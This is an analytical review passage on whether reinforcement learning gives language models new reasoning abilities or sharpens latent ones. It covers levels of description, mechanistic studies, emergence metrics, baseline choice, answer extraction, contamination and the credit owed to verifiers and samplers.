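Whether combining two skills creates a new one depends partly on what counts as a single skill. Every gain from training raises a similar problem, because it can be described accurately at many levels of detail.

Suppose a model learns to solve algebra problems like this one: if two numbers add up to 7 and multiply to 3, what is the sum of their squares? Trying whole numbers fails because both numbers are irrational. The quick method uses the identity $a^2+b^2=(a+b)^2-2ab$, which gives $49-6=43$. Say the model gets 3% of such problems right in one attempt before RL and 85% afterwards.

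| Grain | What changed | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | At some points the model prefers a different next token | No, the base model could already write every token |
| Whole trajectories | Complete correct solutions became common | Open: it depends on how often the base model wrote one |
| Problem-solving steps | The model chooses the identity, or applies it, more reliably | Open: it may already have been able to do either |
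| Task families | The model solves sum-and-product problems | Often yes, since it used to fail nearly all of them |
| Internal mechanisms | Some computation inside the model is stronger, or is there for the first time | Open: it depends on what the base model computed |

A coarser description can make a gain look less new. Described as "does algebra" rather than "solves sum-and-product problems", the gain looks less new because the base model could already do some algebra. The evidence on composition from Qu and from Yuan and colleagues also depends on how finely the capability is described, since their models could know every operation and still fail at problems that combine them.

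### Tokens and trajectories

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) mixed the outputs of Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The mixture used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0% in a single attempt, the RL-trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%. The mixture recovered about 90% of the gain, although the RL-trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

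The mixture's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent is about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. None of these was the base model's most likely token, so the base model gave each a probability of at most one half. Its chance of producing all 250 by itself was therefore below one in $10^{75}$.

Any particular text of 6,000 tokens is extremely improbable, usually even under the model that wrote it, so a solution's low probability under the base model doesn't make it new. Almost every long answer is new if only identical texts count as the same trajectory, but if all solutions by the same method count as the same, the base model may have written many. Pass@k is looser still, since it treats all trajectories with the right final answer as equivalent.

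The ability to continue a solution is easily confused with the ability to produce the whole solution. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that adjusting a few critical tokens activates reasoning trajectories "already present in the base model". But a base model that continues well from someone else's choices might never have made those choices itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the RL-trained model's opening word, "Alright", but used the base model's first choices wherever the two models later disagreed, accuracy was only 14.7%. The opening word alone gave 13.2%, or 35% of the gain, so a cue explains much less on these problems than it did on MATH-500 in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

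Zhang and colleagues also tried sharpening the base model directly by sampling whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. So RL probably does more than favour the responses that were already most likely. However, the sampling method also increased the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%.

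### Planning, execution and verification

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, describe mathematics at the level of steps. They divide it into planning (choosing the steps), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (catching errors), and measure the first two.

They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH dataset, then sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem. GPT-4.1-mini summarised each reference solution as a short list of essential steps and checked whether the model's answer included all of them. The share that did is the plan grade. Among those answers, the execution grade is the share that carried out the steps correctly. Success then splits roughly into two factors:

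$$p \approx P(\text{valid plan}) \times P(\text{correct execution} \mid \text{valid plan})$$

If the plan grade stays at 80%, for example, raising the execution grade from 50% to 90% raises success from 40% to 72%.

Even the smallest model planned most problems correctly, while execution improved steeply with model size. GRPO improved execution at every size and had a smaller effect on planning. It reduced elementary mathematical mistakes and basic errors of logic, but not errors involving high-school mathematics. It also made accuracy much less sensitive to temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Qin and colleagues call this "temperature distillation" and suspect that training makes a model less affected by irrelevant wording. In one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of success had depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block".

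GRPO enabled the models to solve two problems they had never solved before in a subset of the training data, and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues call this limit a coverage wall and define it as the limit of pass@k as $k$ goes to infinity. Taken literally, that limit is 100% unless the sampling excludes some tokens, but they measured pass@64 at each model's best temperature, with five random seeds. A problem with no successes in those 320 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

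They blame the wall on weak planning. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from a high average plan grade. The plan grade on the unsolved problems would be better evidence.

The line between planning and execution also depends on how detailed the summary is. In the algebra problem, choosing the wrong identity is an execution error if the summary says only "find the sum of squares from the sum and product", but a planning error if the summary names the identity. This may explain why Qin and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those of Venhoff and colleagues, who concluded that RL mainly teaches models when to use steps they can already carry out. Venhoff and colleagues chose a kind of step for each sentence, and many of those choices would fall inside a single step of a three- or four-step plan. Qin and colleagues also started from different models, which already had post-training.

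Qin and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a small model had to infer a sequence of actions from the question and then apply them. RL raised coverage a little on this task, and raised it more when they removed misleading context, allowed fewer actions, or supplied four times as much RL data. They caution that brute-force sampling works better in such a small space than it would on real problems.

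### Features and circuits

Even a detailed description of behaviour cannot show whether the trained model solves the algebra problem with a computation the base model already contained. Two older studies investigated this question by examining the internals of models, though the models had been trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) count a model as having a capability if a linear readout from some layer gives the right result on every input of the relevant kind, even when the model's final output is wrong. They trained small models to count letters, mostly one particular letter, and then fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the second letter always occurred exactly once more than the first, so a model could succeed by adding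 one to its old count. After gentle fine-tuning on such data, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old behaviour. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an old capability a wrapper. In some models, a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut did change the underlying computation. Their main finding, that old capabilities survive fine-tuning, does not show where a newly gained one comes from.

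In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested models on a task that lists the contents of seven boxes and asks what is in one of them. Llama-7B scored 66%, and versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%. In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) were enough to reproduce the full 66%. The same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models scored 72% or 73% on their own. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. By these figures, however, those heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained, and the fine-tuned models' own circuits had 175 heads. The mechanism is therefore partly new if it includes everything the fine-tuned models use, rather than just the original 72 heads.

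#### Tracking RL with a fixed set of features

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) applies a similar approach to RL, mainly in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The researchers pooled activations from the starting model and from checkpoints saved during 600 steps of GRPO, and trained one sparse autoencoder on all of them. Each of its 12,288 features therefore stands for the same direction throughout training. For feature $f$, the drift is the change in its mean activation between the start and the final step $T$:

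$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

A feature with positive drift has become stronger. A new one would start near zero and then rise.

Most of the change was in about ten features, mainly in late layers. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while the weakened ones responded to things like the objects and units in a problem. In the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the strengthened features were also mostly related to formatting.

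Adding the strengthened features to the starting model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL-trained model's 17.5%. But this score counts only answers inside a particular tag or box. When the grader ignored the format, the starting model scored 27.5%, the steered model 33.3% and the RL-trained model 30.8%. The reported confidence intervals imply 120 test problems, so RL added only four correct answers by this second measure. The experiment explains well how this model learned to present its answers, but RL hardly improved its mathematics.

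A separate group of arithmetic features complicates the claim that RL mostly draws out abilities the starting model already had. Removing them from the RL-trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, but activating them in the starting model recovered only 6 points of the 34-point gain from RL. The features stayed active while the RL-trained model wrote but faded in the starting model. RL may therefore have added the ability to sustain features the model already had.

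A fixed set of features could also miss something new in several ways. This one leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a new direction could lie there. The main drift measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they would miss a computation that starts halfway through a solution. Averaging hides a feature that fires on one problem in a thousand. A feature that appears only in the last few checkpoints contributes little to the pooled data, so the autoencoder may not learn to represent it. New connections between old features might not show up as features. The paper announces a synthetic benchmark for testing whether RL can create new features, but gives no results from it.

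The features that RL strengthens also depend on how difficult the training problems are. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) likewise tracked one set of features throughout training. Easy problems mainly strengthened features for direct answers and basic computation and suppressed those for deliberate reasoning, while problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning. A result from one training set may therefore not hold for another.

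A rise in a feature's activation from zero during training would not prove that the feature was new, because it might already be active in the base model on other prompts. Researchers could check this by searching for prompts that activate it in the base model.

### How the score can create a leap

A scoring rule also affects how finely a capability is described, because it determines which differences between answers count. The best-known argument about this concerns increasing model size, not RL. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the metric. According to the passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly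 emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change.

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and is marked correct only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises steadily from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, 4% and 21%. On a graph of correct answers, the ability seems to appear from almost nothing, even though accuracy per token rose in a straight line.

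*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, across 19 models, scores on a reasoning benchmark stayed near zero until about $2 \times 10^{25}$ training operations and then rose suddenly. But the last step in one group of problems was simple division, which hardly seems like an ability that only large models have. The paper suggests that errors accumulated over the earlier steps.

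The choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks using the probability the model gave the correct option, which can change gradually. Performance still began to improve only after the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that other researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and internal representations within single training runs. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect changes in mechanism.

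A smooth metric can also hide sudden gains. If a model learns a thousand small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average score rises gradually. So neither a jump nor a smooth curve is enough to show whether RL has added a new capability.

### Choosing a description

*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that the emergence of a capability is independent of metrics, and that the only real way to detect it is to find what changed in the network's representations. This has some appeal because a mechanism could explain why a model succeeds. But mechanisms can also be described at different levels of detail. Prakash and colleagues' results look different depending on how many heads the circuit includes. A new computation can also use old features.

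For someone who uses a model, it is natural to describe a capability as a family of tasks they need done, at the reliability they need. If a model can now do a student's sum-and-product homework, the student has gained something whether or not the model contains any new features. But users group tasks in different ways, and those who know that a model can now do this homework still don't know what else it can do.

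Predicting transfer is a better standard for the RLVR dispute because researchers can use it to test competing descriptions of the same gain. If training taught the identity $a^2+b^2=(a+b)^2-2ab$, the model should also do better at finding the diagonal of a rectangle with perimeter 14 and area 3 ($\sqrt{43}$). If it taught careful arithmetic, scores should rise on unrelated problems with similar calculations. If it taught an answer format, the gain should appear wherever the grader requires that format and mostly disappear elsewhere.

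In the study with the fixed set of features, GRPO on GSM8K raised accuracy by 23 points when scoring took the format into account and by 5 when it didn't. On MATH-500, the gains were 13 and 3 points. "Learned to present answers properly" predicts this pattern much better than "learned mathematics". A description in terms of mechanisms can be useful in the same way, if it predicts which other problems the model will get better at solving.

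Transfer shows what a model learned, but not whether it was new. To find that out, researchers have to test the base model for a capability described at the same level of detail. If the identity explains the gain, they should check whether the base model could already use it on the rectangle problem or when a prompt named it. The base model may have been able to use the identity even if it failed on the original family of problems, but its ability to write every token of the solution is no evidence of this.

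## Which starting model the gain is measured against

To show that training added a capability, researchers have to test the model before that training. But "the base model" may mean a network trained only on web text, one that has also had mid-training on worked reasoning, or one that has already had SFT. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo checkpoints, one from before mid-training and one from during it, whose scores on synthetic arithmetic differed by 11 points before any RL. The way researchers prompt, sample and grade a model can shift its score even more without changing its weights.

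### The same answers, graded twice

Most benchmarks use an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in a model's text and compares it with the correct one. Extractors taken from mathematics code often accept an answer only inside a LaTeX box, and RL teaches models to put it there. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of RL's apparent gain comes from learning this format. Lyu generated answers from released pairs of base and RL-trained models and graded each answer with two extractors, one from public code and a new one that also accepts plain statements such as "The correct answer is B".

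On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, a box-only extractor put the gain from RL at 30.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The new extractor put it at 9.8 points on exactly the same outputs. If $h$ is the public extractor and $\omega$ the new one, the share of the gain that is only format is

$$1 - \frac{\text{acc}(\text{RL}, \omega) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, \omega)}{\text{acc}(\text{RL}, h) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, h)}$$

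which comes to 68% here. Across four 7-billion-parameter pairs and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, a format share of 82%. Lyu pooled only comparisons in which the public extractor showed a clear gain, which could inflate the share, but including every non-zero gain still gave 75%. When other language models read a sample of the answers without seeing the key, the share was 77%.

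This doesn't carry over to the main RLVR experiments on mathematics. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, so extractors that read only boxed answers missed very few. Lyu also found almost no format gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe. The multiple-choice figures are not corrections to published scores, because the public code doesn't use its box-first extractors on those tests.

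Token limits can also hide answers. Lyu allowed 2,048 new tokens, and nearly all outputs from the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached that limit, so the new extractor could not recover the model's answers reliably enough to measure a gain.

Pretraining also creates a problem that no extractor can fix. It optimises a model to continue text plausibly, which isn't the same as answering correctly, as *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, points out. In one of the paper's examples, a base model writes a wrong option and then explains, as a teacher would, why it is wrong. A grader that takes the first letter records a failure of reasoning, although the text as a whole is good teaching.

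### Prompts and sampling settings

Chat templates, which mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins, are unfamiliar to many base models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the official template sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematical version. Much of the mathematical model's apparent gain from RL only restored the score it had without the template before RL. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that chat templates lowered the accuracy of all six models tested on 200 mathematics questions. The problem predates RLVR. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) reports that a slight change of template cut Llama 2-70B's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 74.0 to 55.5.

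Such effects may have inflated published results. Chandak and colleagues (2025) compared the base-model scores reported in seven RL papers with official scores. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the papers' baselines were "significantly underreported" and suggests prompt wording, length limits and parsing errors as possible causes. If a paper reports a base-model score that is ten points too low, the first ten points of its reported RL gain require no training.

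A low sampling temperature can make a latent capability look absent. At temperature $T$, sampling software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A token with a 10% chance against a single 90% alternative at $T = 1$ falls to about 2.5% at $T = 0.6$. If a solution depends on five such tokens, it becomes about 1,000 times rarer, and a test with a fixed number of samples could easily miss it.

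Using the same temperature for both models can bias the comparison. RL usually narrows a model's choices, so the trained model may need a higher temperature to produce varied answers, while *GPT-Fathom* notes that base models tend to do worse as temperature rises. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a higher temperature or a looser top-p cut-off improved pass@k at large $k$. Its 32-billion-parameter RL-trained model also stayed above its base model on AIME at every $k$ tested. The paper advises caution in treating pass@k as the boundary of a model's reasoning. I think that's right, because whether the base model overtakes the trained one at $k = 256$ depends partly on the sampling settings.

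### Problems the base model has already seen

A base model is contaminated if its training data included test problems or their solutions. Such a model can answer correctly by recall, and RL can make it do so more often. On a graph, the resulting gain in score looks just like a gain from RL eliciting latent mathematical ability.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for contamination by giving a model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it writes the remaining 40% word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems for which it does.

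| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is hard to explain without memorisation, especially as the same Qwen model scored zero on the newest problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only the first 60% of each question. The test is weaker evidence of memorisation when the model sees 80% of the text. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B then each complete 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, presumably because short endings are easy to guess.

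On AIME 2024, the two Qwen models completed the text of four and six of the 30 problems. Memory could therefore account for some of the 23 problems that Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model solved. A model might also remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not answer from memory. Its accuracy fell steadily as the expressions got longer, as one would expect if the model were calculating. RL with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past what the paper calls the model's performance ceiling. For MATH-500, the paper takes pass@16 as a plausible upper bound on the starting model's performance. If it set the ceiling for the arithmetic problems in the same way, that ceiling is low by the standards of this dispute, because it allows the starting model only sixteen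 attempts at each problem.

#### Reasoning written by other models

A model can pass the completion test even if it learned from another model's reasoning, because its training data might contain thousands of model-written solutions to similar problems but none of the test questions. If a model trained with RL wrote those solutions, pretraining on them is a form of distillation. Later RL may then elicit a "latent" capability that came from RL on the other model.

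Checking where a starting model's behavior came from requires access to its training data. Wang and colleagues could trace OLMo's "Okay" cue to its source because OLMo's training data is public. Nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen, whose synthetic mathematics and code data remain undisclosed. The many RLVR studies that start from Qwen can therefore show what was latent in its released weights, but not that ordinary pretraining on human text put it there.

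### Models with a known past

Some researchers avoid the problem by training their own base models. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text plus up to three sets of model-written solutions. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral each wrote a set as code, in different styles, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrote the third in ordinary language. Each set has recognisable features, so the researchers could tell which one an answer imitated.

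RL on GSM8K problems quickly made the models write almost entirely in one of these formats. In a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three, the GPT-3.5 style became dominant within one pass through the problems, which was also when accuracy rose most. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose by about 5%, while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. With a stronger KL penalty, the model still used some of the other formats and pass@64 held steady, while single-attempt accuracy was similar.

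The format a model used after RL was usually its most accurate one, but not always. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the Mixtral style and 28% in the GPT-3.5 style, and RL moved it to the GPT-3.5 style. With twice as much Mixtral data in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar, but the model moved to the Mixtral style and ended up less accurate. A 1-billion-parameter model moved to ordinary language after RL, although this was its rarest format at the start and the GPT-3.5 style was more accurate.

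These results are the clearest evidence that RL can amplify something specific from pretraining, but they trace a format back to pretraining, not a skill. RL still improved a model pretrained only on the GPT-3.5 solutions, which had no other format to switch to. RL on GSM8K also raised the 1-billion-parameter models' scores on the harder MATH-500, for example from 33.4% to 43.6% for a model pretrained on Llama's solutions and from 4.8% to 9.6% for one pretrained only on GPT-3.5's. On recent AIME problems, pass@64 rose while pass@1 barely moved, the reverse of the usual sharpening pattern. I wouldn't put much weight on that rise, because 64 random guesses would solve an AIME problem about 6% of the time.

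#### Just beyond what pretraining covered

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the data more tightly. They generated all of it with a program, so it contained no reasoning from other language models. Each item was a word problem built from a graph of quantities, with its difficulty set by the number of arithmetic operations. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL on different ranges of operation counts. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which removes most lucky guesses.

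On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations in 128 attempts, and RL on that range raised pass@128 on them by up to 42%. This training also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the sharpening and expansion results come from different levels of difficulty relative to pretraining. This is persuasive, but the in-range result is weaker evidence of sharpening than it looks, because the base model's pass@128 was already near its maximum and no method could have raised it much.

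They also varied how often one setting, such as a school rather than a zoo, appeared in the pretraining data. The rarer setting appeared only in two-operation problems. When these made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer to that setting. At 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations. In a web-scale corpus that nobody has fully catalogued, researchers would struggle to tell whether a topic is common enough for RL to transfer to it.

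#### Skipping supervised fine-tuning

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints. They then trained each checkpoint with RL alone, with SFT on one worked solution per problem, or with SFT followed by RL on the same problems. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched the usual SFT followed by RL.

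Direct RL raised pass@32 along with pass@1. In the usual sequence, SFT raised pass@32 a good deal and RL then lowered it slightly. So anyone who takes the fine-tuned model as the baseline will report sharpening, even though the final model solves more problems in 32 attempts than the original checkpoint did. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening is largely an effect of the earlier SFT, which has already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

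In this experiment, the researchers tested the raw checkpoints with eight worked examples in the prompt, the number that gave the best scores, and tested the trained models with none. Without the examples, the raw checkpoints would have scored lower and the gain from RL would have looked larger.

One reason for caution is that the headline figures come from runs that worked. With some random seeds, RL on the earliest checkpoints failed, and in one such run pass@32 fell. Direct RL also did less well on the harder MATH problems. On those, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from RL far more than making the model four times larger.

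The conclusion about SFT doesn't fit easily with Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, in which RL started from base models with no separate SFT stage and did not raise pass@k at large $k$. One possible explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data already included material that had the same effect as SFT. Another is that the two studies used different ranges of $k$. Yue and colleagues saw some curves cross only after hundreds of samples, while Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes rare solutions even rarer. Sampling Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints 1,024 times at several temperatures would do much to distinguish between these explanations.

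### Latent since which stage?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, mid-training and RL could both use problems with 11 to 14 operations. Suppose one laboratory teaches these problems in mid-training and another leaves them to RL. A researcher who samples both models just before RL will call the ability latent in the first and may call it new in the second, even if the finished models are equally good at these problems.

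Choosing a starting model gets harder as developers mix the stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for how well its reasoning predicts text in the pretraining corpus. *ExpRL* (2026) uses RL as mid-training, before a second stage of RL. Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging an RL update and an SFT update at every step, which leaves no checkpoint where one kind of training has finished and the other has not started. This gave higher pass@32 than any of their other recipes with one solution per problem, though lower pass@1.

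Several rounds of training can also each count as sharpening and still add up to expansion. Imagine a base model that solves one family of problems once in a thousand attempts, a second once in a million and a third once in a billion. A round of RL makes the first family reliable and, through shared parameters, makes success on the other two a thousand times more likely. The developer pretrains the next model on the results and repeats the process twice. Someone who draws 10,000 samples before each round will find that the model already occasionally solves the family about to become reliable, so every round counts as sharpening. But compared with the original model, the final one has gone from solving the third family once in a billion attempts to solving it reliably, which is expansion by any practical standard.

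The numbers are invented, and real training may improve performance on harder problems by less. But Zhang and colleagues did find that training on problems with 11 to 14 operations brought some improvement on problems with 15 to 20. A defender of the sharpening view can't reply that the capability was already latent in some earlier model, because the same reply would apply at every stage back to the random weights at the start of training.

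Despite the regress, "latent" is still meaningful if the claim specifies which checkpoint the capability was latent in. By sampling from Qwen2.5-7B as released, researchers can test whether a capability was latent in that model, which is what matters to a developer deciding whether more RL on it is worth the money. Testing whether pretraining rather than RL originally supplied the capability requires a starting model whose data contains no output from RL-trained models, so sampling the latest checkpoint is not enough.

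### What a fair baseline has to specify

A claim that a capability was absent before training should come with at least the following:

- The exact checkpoint and what is known about its data, including any model-written text and which models wrote it. Where the developer keeps this secret, the claim should be limited to the released weights.
- The best prompt for each model, chosen with equal effort on separate problems, as well as results with a shared prompt. This includes the chat template and any worked examples.
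- Temperature, top-k and top-p settings, tuned for each model at the $k$ in question.
- The token limit, and how many answers it cut off.
- Grades from at least two extractors. Someone should also read a sample of the base model's "wrong" answers, since checking only the correct ones catches lucky guesses but misses answers that the grader failed to find.
- Results on problems written after the checkpoint's training data ended, with a completion test for any older benchmark.
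- The number of samples per problem, on the training problems as well as the held-out ones, since RL can build on rare successes in training, as it did with Gemma in Qu's experiment.

Qu recommends fixing the decoding settings, sampling budget and thresholds before anyone sees the results of post-training. Otherwise a researcher who wants to report a new capability can choose a weak baseline, and one who wants to deny it can keep adding samples and better prompts until the base model succeeds.

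## Credit to the model or to the model with its verifier and sampler

Anyone who samples a base model until it solves a problem also needs a way to recognise the solution. When Yue and colleagues counted an AIME problem as solved at $k = 1{,}024$, the model had written 1,024 answers and a program had checked them against an answer key. Credit for the success belongs to both the model and the program, and the program's share can be large.

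### Ten bits from an answer key

Picking one item out of 1,024 takes $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits of information, about as much as stating an AIME answer, which is an integer from 0 to 999. If a model simply listed all of those integers, identifying the correct one would depend entirely on the answer key.

With a real model, the key's contribution depends on the success rate $p$. Suppose a program throws away wrong answers until a right one appears. The KL divergence between the answers it passes on and the answers the model writes is then

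$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

This is 10 bits for a problem that the model solves about once in 1,000 attempts, and 1 bit for a problem it solves half the time. More generally, a scorer may rank $n$ answers and return the best. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for this case, which is accurate when the model could write far more than $n$ different outputs. For 1,024 answers, the formula gives 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits.

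Mao and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to picking the best of several training runs. Researchers make that choice only once for a whole test set, though, while choosing among 1,024 answers to each problem can convey 10 bits per problem, or 300 bits over the 30 problems of AIME24.

### Checkers that need no answer key

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. It needs the statement of the theorem but, unlike an answer key, doesn't depend on someone having already solved the problem, so a model and a proof assistant could together prove a theorem that no one has proved before.

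Both kinds of checker can supply 10 bits, so counting bits does not distinguish them. Mao and colleagues observe that a well-posed mathematics problem determines its answer. They write this as $H(Y \mid X) = 0$, meaning that the question $X$ leaves no uncertainty about the answer $Y$, though the answer must still be computed. A proof assistant does a part of the work that takes little computation, while an answer key supplies the result of the part that takes a lot.

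Unit tests for code are somewhere in between. Someone who understands the task has to write them, but this is often much easier than writing the program, and many programmers have tests before they have working code. If the tests are good enough to catch wrong programs, a high pass@k means that a programmer could often get a working program by sampling k times and running the tests. When only an expert can check the answers, the expert deserves much of the credit for finding the one good answer in 1,024.

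### What evaluators hold fixed

Harding and Sharadin count a feature of the set-up as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations of that model. They identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so they class everything else as background conditions. This includes even the software that splits text into tokens, because evaluators sometimes change it.

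By this rule, temperature and the sampling method are not part of the model, since researchers vary them constantly. A Python interpreter is not part of the model if people test the model both with and without it, but it is part of a product that always runs with it. When software chains many model calls in complex ways, as search systems do, Harding and Sharadin think it appropriate to treat the whole system as a new model.

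They call the choice of boundary largely conventional, and the rule does depend on habit. A company could make its own software part of the "model" just by never letting anyone test the weights without it.

A more serious problem is that the rule allows procedures that use the answer key. Drawing 1,024 samples and using the key to pick a correct one would also count as a background condition, and many base models would succeed reliably under it. The prompts that contained the worked-out sums caused the same problem. One fix is to credit the model only when the procedure is the same for every problem and uses no information about which answer is right.

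### Sampling without a verifier

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested a procedure that meets this condition. They tried to draw whole answers from the power distribution, which raises each answer's probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

They used $\alpha = 4$, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

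Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the distribution one token at a time, without regard to what can follow. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete answer, with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three, with probability 0.2 each. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $0.6^4$, so it chooses B about 84% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $3 \times 0.2^4$, so it chooses A about 84% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer.

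Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two texts at a time:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The software replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right)$, where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$.
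4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats, up to 3,072 tokens.

Karan and Du compared this with running GRPO on the MATH training problems. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and GPQA has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The table shows percentage accuracy for a single final answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
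|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
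| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

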